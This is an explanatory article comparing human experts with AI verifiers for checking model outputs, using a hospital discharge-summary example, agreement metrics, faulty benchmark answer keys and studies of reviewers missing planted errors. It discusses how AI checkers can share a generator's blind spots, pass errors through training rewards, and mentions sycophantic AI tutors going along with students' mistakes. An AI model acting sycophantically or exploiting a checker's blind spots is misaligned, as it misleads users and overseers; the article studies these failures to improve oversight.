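# Checking AI Outputs: Human Experts Compared with AI Verifiers

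## What does it mean to validate a model's output?

Validating a model's output means deciding whether an answer, report, diagnosis or proof from an AI model is correct, or at least good enough to use. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind today's chatbots, write fluently whether or not they are right, so fluent writing is poor evidence that an answer is correct. The checker may be a domain expert, who has professional training or experience in the field, or an AI verifier, which is a second AI model (or a second run of the same one) instructed to judge the output. Research papers often call the verifier an "LLM judge". The model that produced the output is called the generator.

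Suppose a hospital uses a generator to draft the discharge summary for a patient's family doctor. The patient has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, and the draft includes a CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which estimates stroke risk by adding up points for age, sex and past illnesses. The generator missed an earlier stroke recorded deep in the notes, so the score is two points too low, and a doctor who relies on it may not prescribe a blood thinner. A cardiologist who rereads the notes will probably find the stroke, though perhaps not at the end of a long shift, and cardiologists have limited time for such checks. A second model can read the notes in seconds for very little money. It may find the stroke, but it may also miss the same line and pass the draft as correct. The hospital is then arguably worse off than with no check, because the staff believe the summary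 has been checked.

Many businesses already use one AI model to check another. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reported on a GWI survey which found UK business leaders doing this although they knew that AI makes mistakes. AI was an everyday tool for 81% of them, and 56% had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Databox's *Using AI You Don’t Trust* (2026) surveyed more than 100 business users. In the previous 30 days, 37% had put the same question to a different AI, which made this the most common way of checking, while 29% had asked a colleague to look and 23% had reworked the numbers from the source data. The sample is small and Databox sells analytics software, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Gaetano (2026), in *84% of execs trust AI is accurate*, reported that 26% of executives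 said internal audits had found AI errors that had reached the board or an outside audience.

### Scoring, training and release

The hospital has to decide about one document, but much of the research on AI verifiers concerns other uses. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of the field, lists comparing and scoring models, providing reward signals for training, and selecting synthetic training data. How much error is acceptable in a checker depends heavily on what it is used for.

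When developers score a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, they want a total, in which grading mistakes can cancel out. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared physicians with an AI verifier on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and an AI assistant. The assistant's accuracy was 72.2% according to the physicians and 71.1% according to the verifier. A developer could use either figure to judge roughly how good the assistant is. But similar totals do not show that the physicians and the verifier objected to the same answers.

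In training, the checker's verdict becomes a reward, and the generator shifts towards whatever earns it. If the checker is consistently wrong in some way, the generator learns the same mistake. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, tested this in a controlled experiment. They trained two identical copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to compute medical scores like the one in the discharge summary. The only difference was the answer key. One copy trained on a benchmark's original answers, many of them faulty, and the other on recomputed answers. Both started at 28% accuracy on 50 cases that physicians had worked out for themselves. The copy trained on the original answers improved to 38.4% and the other to 51.9%, a difference of 13.5 percentage points.

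When a checker decides whether to release a single output, the direction of its errors matters as well as their frequency. If it approves a summary that understates a patient's stroke risk, that patient is not helped by its mistakenly holding back a good summary elsewhere. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compared an AI verifier's ratings of chatbot replies to suicidal users with clinicians' ratings. Out of 1,350 pairs of ratings, the verifier understated the danger in 61 and overstated it in 53. These errors nearly offset each other in an average safety score, but the 61 understatements are the main concern when deciding which replies may reach a user.

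*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams that run AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) about how they check outputs. Of 31 respondents, 74% relied on people and 52% on an AI verifier, including 39% who used both. Some of the people were operators or end users rather than experts.

### A worked example

Suppose a checker, human or AI, reviews 1,000 discharge summaries, 900 of them right and 100 wrong. It accepts 95% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones.

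| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary is right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Summary is wrong | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

The 30 wrong summaries that the checker accepts are false acceptances. The 45 correct ones it rejects are false rejections, and somebody has to spend time on them needlessly. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, here 855 out of 885, or 96.6%. The checker's accuracy is the share of all its verdicts that are right, here 855 plus 70 out of 1,000, or 92.5%.

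A checker that accepted every summary without reading it would be 90% accurate, because 90% of the summaries are right. Raw accuracy makes any checker look better than it is when most outputs are right.

Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. It starts from agreement, which is how often two parties give the same verdict, and takes out the amount that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

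Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two parties gave verdicts independently, each at its usual rate. In the example the parties are the checker and the truth, and pₒ is 0.925. The outputs are right 90% of the time and the checker accepts 88.5% of them, so by chance the checker and the truth would agree on "right" in 0.9 × 0.885 = 0.7965 of cases and on "wrong" in 0.1 × 0.115 = 0.0115. That makes pₑ 0.808, and kappa is 0.117 / 0.192, or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means chance-level agreement, which is what a checker that accepts everything gets.

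All of these figures depend on the generator as well as the checker. If the same checker reviews summaries from a worse generator, with 500 wrong in 1,000, it accepts 475 right ones and 150 wrong ones. Precision drops to 76% and accuracy to 82.5%, while kappa rises slightly, to 0.65. A precision figure from one generator therefore does not automatically apply to another.

In practice, raw agreement can be much higher than kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI verifiers on MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers that human experts had compared. The verifier with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the experts' preference 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. The gap is this large partly because the 84.9% leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the same model reached 95.6%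 agreement and a kappa of 0.90.

An error rate also depends on which cases are counted. In the suicide-risk study, understated ratings were only 4.5% of all ratings, but most replies were not highly dangerous. Of the 106 cases that the clinicians' consensus rated as having high potential for harm, the weakest AI verifier tested missed 24 and the best missed 16. In the discharge example, the 30 false acceptances are 3% of all summaries but 30% of the wrong ones, and the second figure describes how well the checker catches errors.

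Researchers who want to measure both false acceptances and false rejections have to look for them separately. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used an AI verifier to decide whether reported software flaws matched known vulnerabilities. Two doctoral students in security judged 50 of the reports without seeing the verifier's verdicts. The verifier agreed with them on 48 and wrongly rejected the other two. The researchers then checked every report the verifier had accepted and found one false acceptance. This second check measured the verifier's precision, but it covered only accepted reports, so the evidence on false rejections is still limited to the sample of 50.

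### Who says what the right answer is?

The table above depends on knowing which 100 summaries are wrong. In a study, this knowledge comes from reference labels, the verdicts that researchers treat as true when they score a checker. The label for a sum or a formal proof is easy to produce and almost certainly correct, but in expert fields it is often just another expert's verdict.

Sometimes the human expert's judgment is correct by definition. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models of the GPT-4.1 generation, since overtaken, on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. An AI grader's marks diverged substantially from the examining committee's. Since the committee decides who passes, it is hard to say in what sense the grader could have been right. In medicine, by contrast, a physician can overlook a fact about the patient, such as an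 earlier stroke. An AI verifier that disagrees with the physician may be mistaken, or it may have found what the physician missed. A plain agreement rate counts both as failures of the verifier.

Reference labels can be badly wrong. Ye and colleagues checked the labels in MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test of whether models can compute medical scores from patient notes. Its builders had used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and scripts to add up the points. Ye and colleagues had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recompute each answer five times without seeing the original, and generally kept a new answer only if at least four runs agreed. They concluded that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were probably wrong, or gave an answer where the notes did not allow one. One label seems to be based on a confusion of haemoglobin with albumin. Another applied a correction meant for high blood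 sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

Three physician co-authors then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases, most of them without seeing either label. Their answers matched the recomputed label in 37 cases and the original in 10. Because these cases were chosen for their disagreement, the original labels are much more accurate overall than 10 out of 50 suggests. Still, the researchers estimate that the original key lowered current models' scores by 16 to 23 percentage points by marking correct answers as errors. The physicians' answers could also be wrong, since only one physician saw each case and the researchers acknowledge that clinicians miscalculate and disagree.

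Not all reference labels are this bad. JudgeBench consists of paired answers to questions in mathematics, coding and similar subjects, with labels for objective correctness. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) had people re-examine the 69 JudgeBench items on which two AI verifiers had disagreed. They upheld the benchmark's label on 57, overturned it on one, and could not decide on 11.

AI verifiers also can't be relied on to expose bad labels. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined grammar tests in which one sentence in each pair is labeled acceptable. In the English test, BLiMP, native speakers did not support the official answer for 5.5% of the pairs. AI verifiers that had to choose between the two sentences nearly always picked the official answer anyway. They exposed 9% to 20% of the doubtful pairs, while a single human judge exposed 47%.

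Sometimes two reviewers disagree and neither is wrong. When a physician re-examined 200 verdicts of an AI evaluator for *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, the two agreed on 96.5%, and most of the remaining disagreements were about how specific a diagnosis had to be, such as "pneumonia" versus "possible lung infection or tumor progression". Researchers often handle such differences by merging several expert opinions into one label. A verifier's measured agreement can therefore depend on whether it is compared with one expert or with a merged label. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the same AI verifier agreed with individual radiologists 88.8% to 89.9% of the time and with the ruling of a four-member panel 90.5% of the time.

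Merging the experts' labels works less well when the experts differ on principle or the question is ambiguous. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) argues that many such items have no single correct label. In its experiments, the standard practice of picking the verifier that best matches the merged label could select one that performed as much as 34% worse than the one a better method would have chosen.

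### Accuracy, cost and independence

A comparison of experts with AI verifiers has to cover accuracy, cost and independence. Measuring accuracy means counting both the wrong outputs accepted and the correct ones rejected. This requires reliable reference labels, though even a modest number of expert labels can help correct a verifier's score. The cost is mostly expert time, since a hospital can buy more computing in an afternoon but needs much longer to hire more cardiologists.

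Accuracy depends on how many mistakes a checker makes, not where they fall, so it doesn't measure the checker's independence from the generator. A checker that shares the generator's blind spots will pass the errors it was meant to catch. Among the 1,000 summaries, a checker that accepted all 900 right ones and 75 of the 100 wrong ones would have the same 92.5% accuracy as the checker that accepted 30 of the wrong ones.

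Two checkers can also miss the same errors, so their agreement does not prove that they are right. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) used two AI verifiers to check whether AI tutors were sycophantic, meaning that they went along with a student's mistake. The researchers reread 100 randomly chosen cases on which the verifiers had agreed, and overturned 10 that both had passed. Researchers can measure how much two checkers' errors overlap by calculating an error correlation, but only if they have reference labels that neither checker supplied. *JEV-as-a-Judge* points out that a model may agree well with a human annotator and still fail in the same places as other models, so testing an AI verifier against a person does not rule out shared errors.

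## How do human experts check model outputs, and how often do they miss errors?

Researchers usually score AI verifiers against human experts, so the experts' own reliability matters. In three studies from 2026, human reviewers caught 16%, 39% and 44% of the known errors. The studies are small, and few reviewers were senior specialists in the exact subject they were checking, so a well-run expert review can probably catch more.

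### How to run an expert review

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example wants to know how many of its AI-drafted discharge summaries are wrong. It first needs reviewers who can recognize mistakes, which a qualification in the right general field does not guarantee. The hospital can test potential reviewers on summaries with planted errors, such as leaving out a patient's stroke, and keep the people who find the errors without rejecting too many good summaries.

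The reviewers should not know whether a doctor or a model wrote each summary, because that knowledge can change their verdict. They should also record their own verdict before seeing anyone else's, including an AI verifier's. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of an AI judge for teaching videos, 12 reviewers scored every video alone and saw the AI's scores only in a second round.

The hospital also has to choose what kind of verdict it wants. In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer reads two summaries of the same case and picks the better one. This suits a hospital that is choosing between two models, but the better summary may still miss the stroke. To decide whether a summary is fit to send, the reviewer needs a rubric, a written list of criteria such as "mentions every earlier stroke".

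Ratings on vague scales tend to bunch at the top. *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* compared three models that play patients for trainee health professionals. The small panel gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 81% of its ratings, and its members agreed very little, so the ratings could not show whether any model was better than the others. Dong and colleagues had the same problem in a pilot and cut their rubric from 24 criteria to 10, dropping those on which nearly every video got top marks.

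At least two reviewers should judge each summary independently and write down their reasons, because experts know different things and a vote without reasons can hide the one fact that settles a case. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, how they audited Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. In some cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that confirmed the answer, and the others did not.

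Finally, the hospital needs to set a rule for settling disagreements before the review starts. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a fairly strict one when they re-examined all of HLE. Two expert teams separately proposed corrections to each faulty question, with notes on their changes, and a further group of experts chose between the proposals or merged them. If these experts could not establish the right answer, they labeled the question "uncertain" and recorded what kind of specialist might resolve it. Without that option, reviewers have to guess, and their guesses end up in the reference labels.

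### What do reviewers catch when researchers plant errors?

Dong and colleagues recruited their 12 reviewers from universities in Taiwan. All had a degree and teaching experience, so they were experts in teaching, but each scored videos on physics, biology, mathematics and computer science. In the second round, the reviewers saw the AI judge's score and reasoning on each criterion and rated how far they agreed. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that differed from the originals by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the reviewers that the AI could be wrong, but not that they had changed any of its scores. They later excluded errors that were debatable or required outside knowledge to spot, which left 26 planted errors.

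The reviewers caught 44% of these errors, which meant rating their agreement with the score 1 or 2 out of 5. They also objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, with the rate rising from 29% for scores that were two points off to 55% for those that were four points off. They caught 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh.

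The reviewers rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, revising 21% of them where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognize a bad output without acting on it. This reflects less badly on the reviewers than it seems to, because they had already given their own scores and had no reason to move towards an AI score they thought was wrong. But if a hospital sends out every summary that nobody edits, a cardiologist's doubts don't help the patient unless the cardiologist edits the summary.

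In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 discharge summaries were wrong. A single cardiologist who caught 44% of the wrong summaries and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones would stop 44 wrong summaries and hold back 90 good ones. With three cardiologists, the result depends heavily on how the hospital combines their verdicts. The figures below assume that their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for stopping a summary | Wrong summaries stopped (of 100) | Right summaries held back (of 900) |
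|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, who objects | 44 | 90 |
| Three reviewers, at least two object | 41 | 25 |
| Three reviewers, at least one objects | 82 | 244 |

A majority vote greatly reduces false alarms, but it catches slightly fewer errors than one reviewer, because each reviewer misses more than half of the errors. If the main worry is missing a dangerous summary, a single objection should be enough to trigger a second review.

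In practice, reviewers' mistakes are correlated. In one EduPanel video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, the narrator said that DNA is copied in prophase I. It is copied earlier, in interphase. All 12 reviewers accepted the explanation as essentially correct in the blind round, though one commented that they did not know enough biology to judge it. No voting rule would have caught this error, but the AI judge flagged it.

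Clinicians also miss many errors in AI-written medical text. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) discusses a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* in which junior clinicians read medical information from GPT-4o, now an old model. They detected only 15.8% of its hallucinations (false or invented statements), and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. The participants had little experience and the encounters were simulated, so the result may not hold for senior doctors.

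A randomized trial in *NEJM AI* in April 2026 tested physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with clinically significant errors that the researchers had inserted. Ashoo reports accuracy of 90% for the control group and 76% for the group with flawed suggestions. Only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger than 14 points. The course evidently did not prevent the problem, though it is unclear whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

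### How confident are reviewers when they miss an error?

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., October 2026) reported on 36 people who supervised an AI agent as it wrote short Python programs. The participants were not recruited as experts, and 6 described themselves as beginners, 23 as intermediate and 7 as advanced. Each did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed automatic checks in two, and had a "silent defect", an error that the checks did not cover, in the other two. The researchers had told participants that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

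The participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%), they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so asking them how sure they were would reveal little about whether they had succeeded.

Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included very few beginners or advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no measurable association with success. The defects also varied widely in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of those in one task but only 8% in another, so the overall rate of 39% depends on which defects the researchers chose.

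In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had done more than run the compulsory checks, but often their extra checks could not have exposed the problem. For example, one program had to total a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the task's example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

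In 35 cases the participants produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of these they looked at the evidence but did not realize what it meant, and in four more they saw the problem but failed to fix it. So a log showing that a reviewer opened the file, ran some tests and clicked "approve" is weak evidence that anyone has really checked the output. Asking the reviewer which errors they tested for is more useful.

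### Does it matter whether reviewers think an AI produced the output?

The case for hiding an output's authorship from the experts who check it rests partly on an experiment in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026). The participants were 1,339 practicing teachers in Greece, who were experts in the task because marking is part of their job. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were right, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, which made the suggestion too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an AI system, and the teachers then gave their own mark.

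Teachers corrected an unfairly low suggested mark less when they thought an AI had given it. Their marks were on average about 1.6 points away from the fair mark when the harsh suggestion seemed to come from an AI, and about 1.4 points away when it seemed to come from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, which is 22% of the gap under the human label. With lenient suggestions, the label made no statistically significant difference, but that estimate is imprecise and consistent with an effect of about half a point in either direction.

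The label had a small effect compared with the error that teachers left uncorrected under either label. The suggested mark was three points off, and although the correct answer was on the page, the average teacher still ended up well short of the fair mark. Because every teacher saw a suggested mark, the experiment cannot show how far from the fair mark they would have been without one.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect mostly to the teachers' belief in the AI's competence. This explanation is shaky because they collected the teachers' opinions only after the marking, and the teachers rated human graders as more able than the AI in both scenarios. The label had a clear effect among teachers who were confident with technology and no clear effect among the others, but the difference between the two groups is uncertain. Familiarity with technology did not protect teachers from the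 effect, much as experience with AI agents did not help the programmers.

The task was also easier than marking real student work, which does not come with a list of which answers are right. When marking is harder, teachers might rely more on the AI or become more suspicious of it.

### How often are expert-written answer keys wrong?

The faulty labels in MedCalc-Bench, the test of medical scores described earlier, came from a model and some scripts. Specialists wrote the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, but many of those are wrong too. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, audited the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using one of its agents and independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining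 20% or so depended on interpretation.

Hasty review helps explain the wrong answers in the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI acknowledge that they did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. The reviewers, who all had graduate degrees in their fields, mainly checked that questions followed the guidelines.

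The way the organizers selected questions increased the share with wrong official answers. Contributors were supposed to submit a question only if leading AI models failed it. When the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly counts as having failed, so the question passes the filter. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of these stumped the models. Suppose the official answer was wrong in just 3% of the attempts, or 2,100. Nearly all of those would pass, making up about 16% of the 13,000. Because the filter can turn a modest error rate among specialists into a large one in the finished benchmark, HLE is a poor guide to how often experts are wrong in general.

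The organizers replied to FutureHouse with their own figures. They had students from top US universities fully solve a sample of 200 questions, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and then did the same with another 200. From this they estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, though the solvers were students. A separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions found disagreement of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question. The 25% figure is close to FutureHouse's result, and the organizers argue that the one-reviewer rule is close to its method, so much of the dispute is about how to settle disagreements between reviewers.

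The organizers also say that some answers draw on a contributor's own laboratory work, which outsiders can't easily confirm in the literature. That may be true, but then outsiders have to take those answers on trust.

Zhai and colleagues have since reviewed all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Among the questions that did not pass unchanged, about half of the official answers were still valid. In mathematics, 37% of the answers in this group were invalid. Many revisions fixed only the formatting or the worked solution, and a faulty solution does not affect a model's score if the final answer is right.

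Some of the mistakes are quite basic. One question concerned a technique for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. The question was what the acceptance rate would be if the two models were identical. The official answer was "less than 1", because of tiny numerical differences in hardware calculations, but the question was about the theory, in which the rate is exactly 1.

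Correcting the benchmark raised the measured accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 from 39% to 47%, with similar gains for other models. The size of the gain should be treated with some caution because the corrected answer key is not fully independent of the kind of model it scores. Human experts made the final decisions, but Zhai and colleagues had leading models attempt each question eight times and used the results as evidence about which of the benchmark's answers were wrong.

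### Why do experts miss errors?

Lack of time is the most obvious reason experts miss errors. Ashoo, a physician, divides checking an AI's medical answer into three parts. The reviewer has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, that the AI has interpreted them properly, and that its conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient. Looking up a citation is easy, but checking the conclusion can mean redoing most of the work, which leaves little reason to use the AI. In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the defect, so the comparison overstates the benefit of slower checking.

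Polished output also gives reviewers little reason to look harder. Participants readily noticed problems when the agent's code visibly failed its checks, but one of them assumed the code was correct when it passed. A visible failure may make people more careful for a while. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This evidence is weak because only six people were in the second situation.

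Seeing a suggested answer can bias a reviewer's own judgment towards it, an effect known as anchoring. Experience does not reliably prevent this. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave listings with manipulated prices to estate agents who had an average of seven to nine years' experience. The prices swayed the agents as much as they swayed undergraduates, though the students admitted the influence and the agents largely denied it. This is a good reason for a cardiologist to work out the stroke score before looking at the one in the draft.

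There is less direct evidence on fatigue. *Bias in the loop*, an experiment with 2,784 people who were apparently not experts, found that participants engaged less when they had to correct the AI errors they flagged, but that is an effect of extra effort, which is not quite the same as tiredness. In the programming study, participants improved over the session. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions did. Practice and feedback seem to have outweighed any tiredness, but a laboratory session is a poor guide to fatigue on a hospital night shift.

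Experts' knowledge is also narrower than their job titles suggest, as the meiosis video showed. A cardiologist may judge the stroke score very well and still miss a mistake about the patient's kidney medication.

Finally, some apparent misses are real differences of opinion. Agreement among the EduPanel reviewers' blind scores was fairly low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.38 (a measure like Cohen's kappa that works for more than two people). In the HLE audit, Zhai and colleagues labeled most of the disputed answers in engineering and the humanities as uncertain because they were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. However, disagreement does not explain the low catch rate for the planted errors, because Dong and colleagues had excluded cases without a clear expert consensus.

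### What do experts know that a text-only model doesn't?

A model that reads only the discharge summary and the notes cannot find a stroke that nobody wrote down, but the cardiologist can question and examine the patient, look at the original scan or phone the family doctor. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists performed better when they had contextual information that the AI lacked, while seeing the AI's predictions did not help them on average.

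In the EduPanel study, the AI judge's average error nearly doubled, from 0.55 to 1.07 points on the five-point scale, when Dong and colleagues removed the video and gave it only the transcript. This gives a rough idea of how much a transcript can leave out. Some of the Greek teachers also wanted information that a written exercise doesn't contain, such as whether a student had been ill, had learning difficulties or had missed lessons because the teacher was absent.

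Experts also have tacit knowledge, which they learned through practice and may never have put into words. A chemist may know that a particular reaction rarely works in the lab, even though it looks fine on paper. A ward doctor may know that one clinic's letters often list old diagnoses on the last page, where they are easy to miss.

Much of this advantage comes from the experts' access to information. A hospital could close part of the gap by giving an AI verifier the scans and the full patient record. Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on because the experts would first have to write it down.

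## How do AI verifiers check model outputs, and what do they need to see?

The people who set up an AI verifier decide what kind of verdict it gives and what it reads besides the output, and these decisions can matter more than the choice of model. For example, if a verifier checks a hospital discharge summary without the patient's notes, even the best model cannot tell that the summary left out a past stroke.

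### What kinds of verdict can a verifier give?

Suppose the patient in the discharge example is a 70-year-old man with high blood pressure. The draft gives him a stroke-risk score of 2. The correct score is 4, with one point for his age, one for his blood pressure and two for the stroke that the generator missed. The table shows how six kinds of verifier would respond if they worked properly.

| Design | What the verifier receives | Verdict |
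|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail judgement | The notes and the draft | "No. The draft omits the stroke." |
| Pairwise choice | The notes and two drafts, with scores of 2 and 3 | "The second draft is better." |
| Rubric scoring | The notes, the draft and a list of criteria | "Diagnosis 5/5, medication 4/5, past illnesses 1/5." |
| Comparison with a reference answer | The draft's score and a cardiologist's score of 4 | "The scores do not match." |
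| Step-by-step checking | The notes and the sum: age 1, blood pressure 1, stroke 0 | "The third step is wrong." |
| Specially trained verifier | The notes and the sentence "He has never had a stroke" | A 2% probability that the notes support the sentence |

A pass/fail verdict is the easiest to act on. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), the verifier writes brief reasoning and then "Yes" or "No". *TrustJudge* (2025) gives typical instructions for two other formats. In a pairwise choice, the model explains which of two answers is more factually accurate, though the winner can still be wrong. In single-answer scoring, the model rates an answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

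Scoring against several criteria at once seems harder for models than checking one statement against a text. *DTScribe* (2026), which describes a reporting system for digital twins (computer models of real equipment), suggests this may be why its verifier did not reliably predict later performance.

A reference answer gives the verifier a firm basis for checking an output, but someone has to produce that answer first. If a cardiologist has already worked out the patient's score, the verifier has little left to do. Checking against reference answers is therefore better suited to benchmarks, where developers can reuse one answer key for many models, than to a hospital ward.

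Step-by-step checking can locate an error and expose a right answer that rests on bad reasoning, but verifiers don't always check the reasoning. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among their known biases, meaning that a verifier overlooks a logical error and looks only at the final result. Step-by-step checking can also miss omissions. If the draft's calculation had no line for strokes, every line in it would still be correct.

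Developers can also train a model specifically to verify outputs, using examples of good and bad ones. One kind, the reward model, scores another model's answers while that model is being trained. A trained verifier may be much smaller and cheaper than a chatbot, but it may perform poorly on material unlike its training examples.

### Do expert-written criteria help?

A rubric is limited by the knowledge that went into it. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text* (Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) studied this with daily reports from oil and gas drilling. The verifier compared a generated sentence with a reference sentence. In one example, the reference describes lowering a 12¼-inch drilling assembly from 6,213 to 6,401 feet, while the generated sentence has a 12½-inch hole and depths of 6,250 to 6,350 feet. The two sentences look alike to an outsider, but the differences in the numbers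 matter in drilling.

The researchers compared three ways of scoring. In the first, the model gave a single overall score. In the second, it combined eight criteria into a score itself, with half the weight on whether the main operation matched and 6.25% on minor details. In the third, which the researchers recommend, the model scored the same kind of criteria and an ordinary program did the arithmetic.

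Only models with at least 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) tracked the technical constraints effectively. As models grew, instructions distilled from expert annotators worked substantially better than minimal ones. Smaller models misjudged individual criteria, and a detailed rubric carried those mistakes into the score. Expert criteria seem to help only if the model is good enough to apply them. The 70-billion threshold comes from one industry and will probably be outdated soon, since small models keep improving.

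### Why can checking be easier than producing?

The case for AI verifiers rests partly on the idea that a model can recognize a good answer more reliably than it can write one. Sudoku is the standard example. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that solving a puzzle means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a filled grid is trivial. The checker only has to confirm that no number repeats in any row, column or box. Long arguments can also be easier to check than to write. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) argues that a writer has to discover a chain of valid steps, whereas a checker only has to test the steps on the page.

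A model may be unable to check a solution even when checking is easy in principle. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had models solve 288 small, four-by-four Sudoku puzzles and then judge their own solutions. The largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of the puzzles. Of the solutions it rated well, about 26% were correct, a gain of 17 percentage points. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing from checking. Current models should find such puzzles easy, but the same problem could arise with any kind of check that was rare in a model's training.

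To check a factual claim, however, such as whether the patient had an earlier stroke, a reviewer has to search the notes, as the writer did. If the draft doesn't mention a stroke, the reviewer may have to read all the notes to be sure that none occurred. Song and colleagues expected checking to add little on trivia questions, because a model has either learned the fact or it hasn't, and they found a gain of less than one percentage point.

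*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) reports that models can sometimes recognize facts they can't reliably recall. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, but when given proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the right ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. People can similarly recognize a name on a list that they could not have recalled. The advantage of recognition over recall was largest for facts with moderate coverage in the training data. Models could often recall well-known share prices without help, and they could not reliably recall or recognize obscure lottery numbers.

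The wrong answers in the two studies also came from different sources. The models in *Mind the Gap* judged their own mistakes, while Davidson and colleagues supplied altered values. A model that generates a false claim will probably also accept it when checking, so the basketball result may be too optimistic for a verifier that tends to make the same mistakes as the generator.

Verifiers can also make mistakes when facts change. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and then trained them on a different answer. The models began to give the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the old and the new. If a hospital changes its dosing guideline, a verifier working from memory could therefore pass a draft that follows either version. The hospital can avoid much of this risk by giving the verifier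 the current guideline.

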